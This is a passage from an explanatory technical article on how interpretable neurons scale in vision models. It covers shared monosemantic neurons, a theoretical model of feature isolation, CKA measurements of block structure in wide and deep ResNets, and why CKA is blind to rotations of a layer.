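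In OpenCLIP, the percentage of shared neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the percentage among the other neurons fell. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same pattern. Evidence from the kurtosis of a neuron's activations, which needs no judge and is a sign of rare but strong responses, partly supports this result. Kurtosis rose with model size for OpenCLIP's shared neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for the others.

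The group also tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognize what a neuron responds to. They showed it the neuron's top 20 pictures, then had it pick out the five of ten new pictures that activated the neuron strongly. It classified 79% of the new pictures correctly, against 50% expected by chance. This shows that its descriptions carry over to new pictures, but not that its judgments of monosemanticity are right, because a neuron that responds to both teapots and tractors would also be easy to predict, as in the forced-choice test.

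The percentages also depend on how many pictures GPT-5.4 receives. Fewer neurons passed when it received more pictures, but the gap between shared and other neurons remained stable. The gap is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

The opposite trends also make the average hard to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's 10,000 neurons are shared, and that 80% of the shared neurons and 40% of the others are monosemantic. In a model with 100,000 neurons, 4% might be shared, with 90% of the shared neurons and 35% of the others monosemantic.

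| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic shared neurons | 800 | 3,600 |
| Monosemantic other neurons | 3,600 | 33,600 |
| Total | 4,400 | 37,200 |
| Share of all neurons | 44% | 37% |

The larger model has over eight times as many monosemantic neurons, and its best-known ones are clearer, but a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to be monosemantic than one in the smaller model. This kind of pattern could occur even if people find random units no easier to interpret in larger models, as they did in 2023 tests across nine vision models.

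### Why only some features get their own neuron

Dravid and colleagues explain the two trends with a model in which features share a limited amount of isolation. The model ranks features $r = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ from most to least important, and their importance falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The isolation $s_r$ is the variation in a feature's best neuron that comes from that feature, divided by the variation that comes from everything else. An isolation of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variation.

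The network divides up its isolation to maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a mixed feature clearer helps more than purifying one that is already clear. As with capacity in toy models, the best allocation equalises the marginal benefits, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is the same for every feature that has any isolation. This gives

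$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cut-off $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features above any fixed level of isolation. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4.

The table gives the results for $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$. Treating ranks as continuous puts the cut-off at $r_0 = 1+\sqrt{N}$. These choices affect the absolute numbers but not the pattern.

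| Neurons | Features with isolation of at least 3 | Isolation of feature 10 | Isolation of feature 100 | Isolation of feature 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 101 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 158 | 1,005 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 10,019 | 99 | 0.002 |

As the network grows, feature 10 becomes purer and feature 100 gets its own neuron, but feature 1,000 remains mixed with others. In the model, if a feature has isolation $s$ in two networks whose interference is unrelated, the correlation between its best neurons in the two networks is $s/(1+s)$. This is 0.5 for an isolation of 1 and 0.9 for an isolation of 9, so well-isolated features are the most likely to meet the matching rule.

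The explanation is plausible, but it assumes an important part of the answer. In the model, features always outnumber neurons and grow in number at least as fast, so some features must remain mixed however large the network gets. In toy models with a fixed list of features, by contrast, extra capacity eventually lets the network isolate more of them. Simulations recovered the predicted exponents, but the group generated the simulated activations from the formula for $s_r$. The simulations therefore test whether the matching rule can find isolated features, not whether training isolates features this way.

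### Depth and width change together

A larger vision transformer usually has both more layers and wider ones. From ViT-B to ViT-L, two standard sizes, the number of blocks doubles from 12 to 24 and the number of feedforward neurons in each block rises from 3,072 to 4,096. We therefore can't tell which change matters from the scaling law for vision models, or from the theoretical model, which uses the number of neurons regardless of the layers they are in.

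The positions of the shared neurons don't suggest a simple depth effect. In OpenCLIP, these neurons were spread over many depths, and their distribution differed between model sizes. For example, they were concentrated in the early layers of ViT-L, but not consistently in other models.

It is also unclear whether the law holds for convolutional networks. *Rosetta Neurons* found shared units in three ResNet-50s trained in different ways, as well as in convolutional image generators. It typically found about 50 shared concepts for a given set of images and models. But the three ResNets were the same size, so they can't show how the number changes with depth or width.

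### Blocks of similar layers in wide and deep ResNets

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, varied the depth and width of convolutional networks separately. They trained ResNets on the small images of CIFAR-10, some with 32 to 164 layers at the standard width and others with 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. They then measured how similar the layers within each network were to one another.

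Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two layers arrange the same images. Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, shifted so that every column averages zero. The table $K = XX^T$ then records how alike each pair of images is in that layer. If $L$ is the corresponding table for another layer, the basic form of CKA is

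$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}},$$

which is 1 if the layers arrange the images identically, apart from overall scale.

In the smaller networks, the similarity between layers changed gradually with depth. In very wide or very deep ones, many consecutive layers, mostly in the last two stages, had nearly the same representation. Nguyen and colleagues call this a block structure. It also appeared in narrower and shallower networks trained on fewer images, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training data.

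The layers in a block add little to the network's performance. When a simple classifier was trained on each layer's activations, accuracy hardly improved from the start of the block to its end, and removing several groups of layers from the middle stage barely affected the network's accuracy. Extra depth can therefore add layers that contribute little, and extra width can make existing layers contribute little.

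Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) warn in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that uncorrected similarity scores can rise with width even for unrelated layers. The highest score between two networks also tends to rise with depth, because there are more pairs of layers to search. Neither problem is likely to explain the blocks, because Nguyen and colleagues used a version of CKA built on an unbiased estimator and compared every pair of layers instead of reporting only the highest score.

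In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the blocks to a small group of images that activate these layers far more strongly than other images do. In one 164-layer network, these images had blue backgrounds. In another that differed only in its random initialization, they had white backgrounds. When the 10% of images with the strongest effect were left out, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined.

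This explains why the blocks differ so much between training runs, while layers outside them resemble layers at the same relative depth in other networks. It could also affect interpretability scores. If the same blue pictures are among the top images of many channels, each channel would look coherent and could get a high MIS, even though the channels together would cover few concepts.

### Why similar layers can differ in readability

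CKA can't show whether a layer's units are readable, because rotating the layer doesn't change the score. For a rotation matrix $Q$,

$$(XQ)(XQ)^T = XQQ^TX^T = XX^T.$$

Suppose one unit responds only to dogs and another only to ships. A dog picture gives the activations (1, 0) and a ship picture gives (0, 1). Rotating the layer's activations by 45 degrees can change these to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The first unit now responds equally to both pictures, but the distance between the two pairs of activations is unchanged.

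Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to AlexNet, and Godfrey and colleagues applied them to an ordinary ResNet-50. The rotations made units less interpretable, but the CKA between the original and rotated layers would still be 1.

CKA can also change when a unit's interpretability does not. Multiplying one unit's activations by 100 makes that unit dominate the similarity between images, which can change CKA a great deal. But the same images still activate the unit most, so a person would find it just as easy to understand.

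The networks themselves would still be useful for studying readability. Nguyen and colleagues trained ten copies of each CIFAR-10 design from different random starts. Applying the matching rule of Dravid and colleagues to pairs of copies would show how the number of shared channels changes with width at a fixed depth and with depth at a fixed width. On ImageNet, they also trained ResNet-50s with a third stage either 2.8 times as wide or extended from 6 blocks to 17. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 77.97% and 78.00%, so any difference in their channels' readability would be hard to attribute to accuracy.
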